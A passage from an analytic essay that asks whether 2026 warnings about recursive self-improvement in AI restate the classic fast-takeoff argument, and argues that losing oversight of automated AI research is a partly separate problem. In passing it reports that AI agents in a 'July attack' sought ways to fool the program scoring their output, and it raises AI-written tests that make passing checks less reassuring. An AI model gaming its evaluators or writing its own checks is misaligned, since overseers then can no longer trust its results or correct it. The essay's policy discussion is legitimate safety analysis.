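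Someone could expect software progress to stall soon for lack of chips and still expect a fast takeoff later, once robots can build chip factories. Researchers at Forethought think the slower feedback loops in chip production could start gradually and eventually become very fast. An inspector in an AI company's research department would miss this kind of takeoff. Someone who holds this view would still worry about fast takeoff even if the 2026 warnings turned out to be wrong about software.

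### Is the concern new?

The 2026 warnings can reasonably be read as the old argument about fast takeoff with better data. Chan and colleagues cite Turing and Good as forerunners, and Good had already written about machines designing better machines. They also state that their central concern is an intelligence explosion. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reprints, presents loss of control as a result of speed when it mentions a risk that capability "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

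Gradual AI-assisted research is not a new idea either. Christiano expected AIs that were mediocre at research to come before excellent ones, although, according to Astral Codex Ten, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one third. What the companies now say they are doing resembles Davidson's 2023 scenario, which began with coding models that made research a little faster and ended with AI doing the vast majority of it.

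Part of the disagreement comes from the loose use of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Even the leading companies define it differently, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. RSI has therefore been happening for years if any such help counts, but it has not started if the term requires full autonomy. Thickstun said the fear of RSI is largely about a runaway superintelligence, which would make it the same fear that Good's argument inspired.

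This view is right about the danger from speed. The growth equation researchers now use is a more precise form of Good's claim that each machine could build a better one, but the equation's most important exponents remain uncertain. Data from 2026 show that AI can do much of the work Good imagined, but not whether each advance will speed up the next.

The case for a separate problem is stronger on oversight. In 2024 a group of international scientists issued a statement in Beijing that, as quoted by Field and colleagues, said no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". That rule applies to slow improvement as much as to fast improvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warned that governments might miss threats arising from automated AI development. Its authors came from Western and Chinese organisations,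 including Tsinghua and Fudan universities. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, or think it is years away. One professor can't speak for a country, but this hints that people who disagree about speed may still be able to agree on rules for supervision.

OpenAI also treats speed as a separate choice. In September it said that RSI could help with alignment but that "rapid RSI" was not necessarily something to pursue. It said any decision should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. The AI researcher David Krueger, interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), thought it "insane" to hand over the controls completely to a system that isn't clearly aligned. That would be a bad idea even if the system took ten years to build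 its successor.

The fear of losing control is not new. Good's last invention was safe only if it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. But Good was thinking about the finished machine. The 2026 warnings add that people could lose control of the process that produces the machine, including the training data, the code and the tests meant to show whether it is docile. If AI wrote those tests, passing them is less reassuring. This part of the concern differs most clearly from the classic argument, and it became practical only when companies began to delegate the work to AI.

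A sceptic could answer that engineers have always relied on tools whose workings they don't check. Programmers stopped writing machine code decades ago. A program called a compiler now translates their code into it, and hardly any of them read the result. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI research tools the same way, as an ordinary step like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that automation might even improve oversight, just as modern programming languages let people write more complicated software that still does roughly what they intended.

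The comparison with earlier tools such as compilers becomes weaker as companies give their agents more freedom. It is reasonable for an agent that carries out a well-specified change, but less so for one that chooses its own methods and writes the tests by which people judge it. A compiler has a narrow job, and engineers can test it against a written specification. It also doesn't look for ways to fool the program that scores its output, as the agents in the July attack did.

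A better objection is that lost oversight might not be an emergency if progress stayed steady. A company that realised it no longer understood its own models could stop using its agents for some of the work, hire more people and spend two or three years rebuilding that understanding. Competitors would gain some ground, but models would not become vastly more capable in that time. In a fast takeoff, the same company might have only weeks. So lost oversight is a separate problem from fast takeoff, but much of its urgency comes from the possibility of a fast takeoff.
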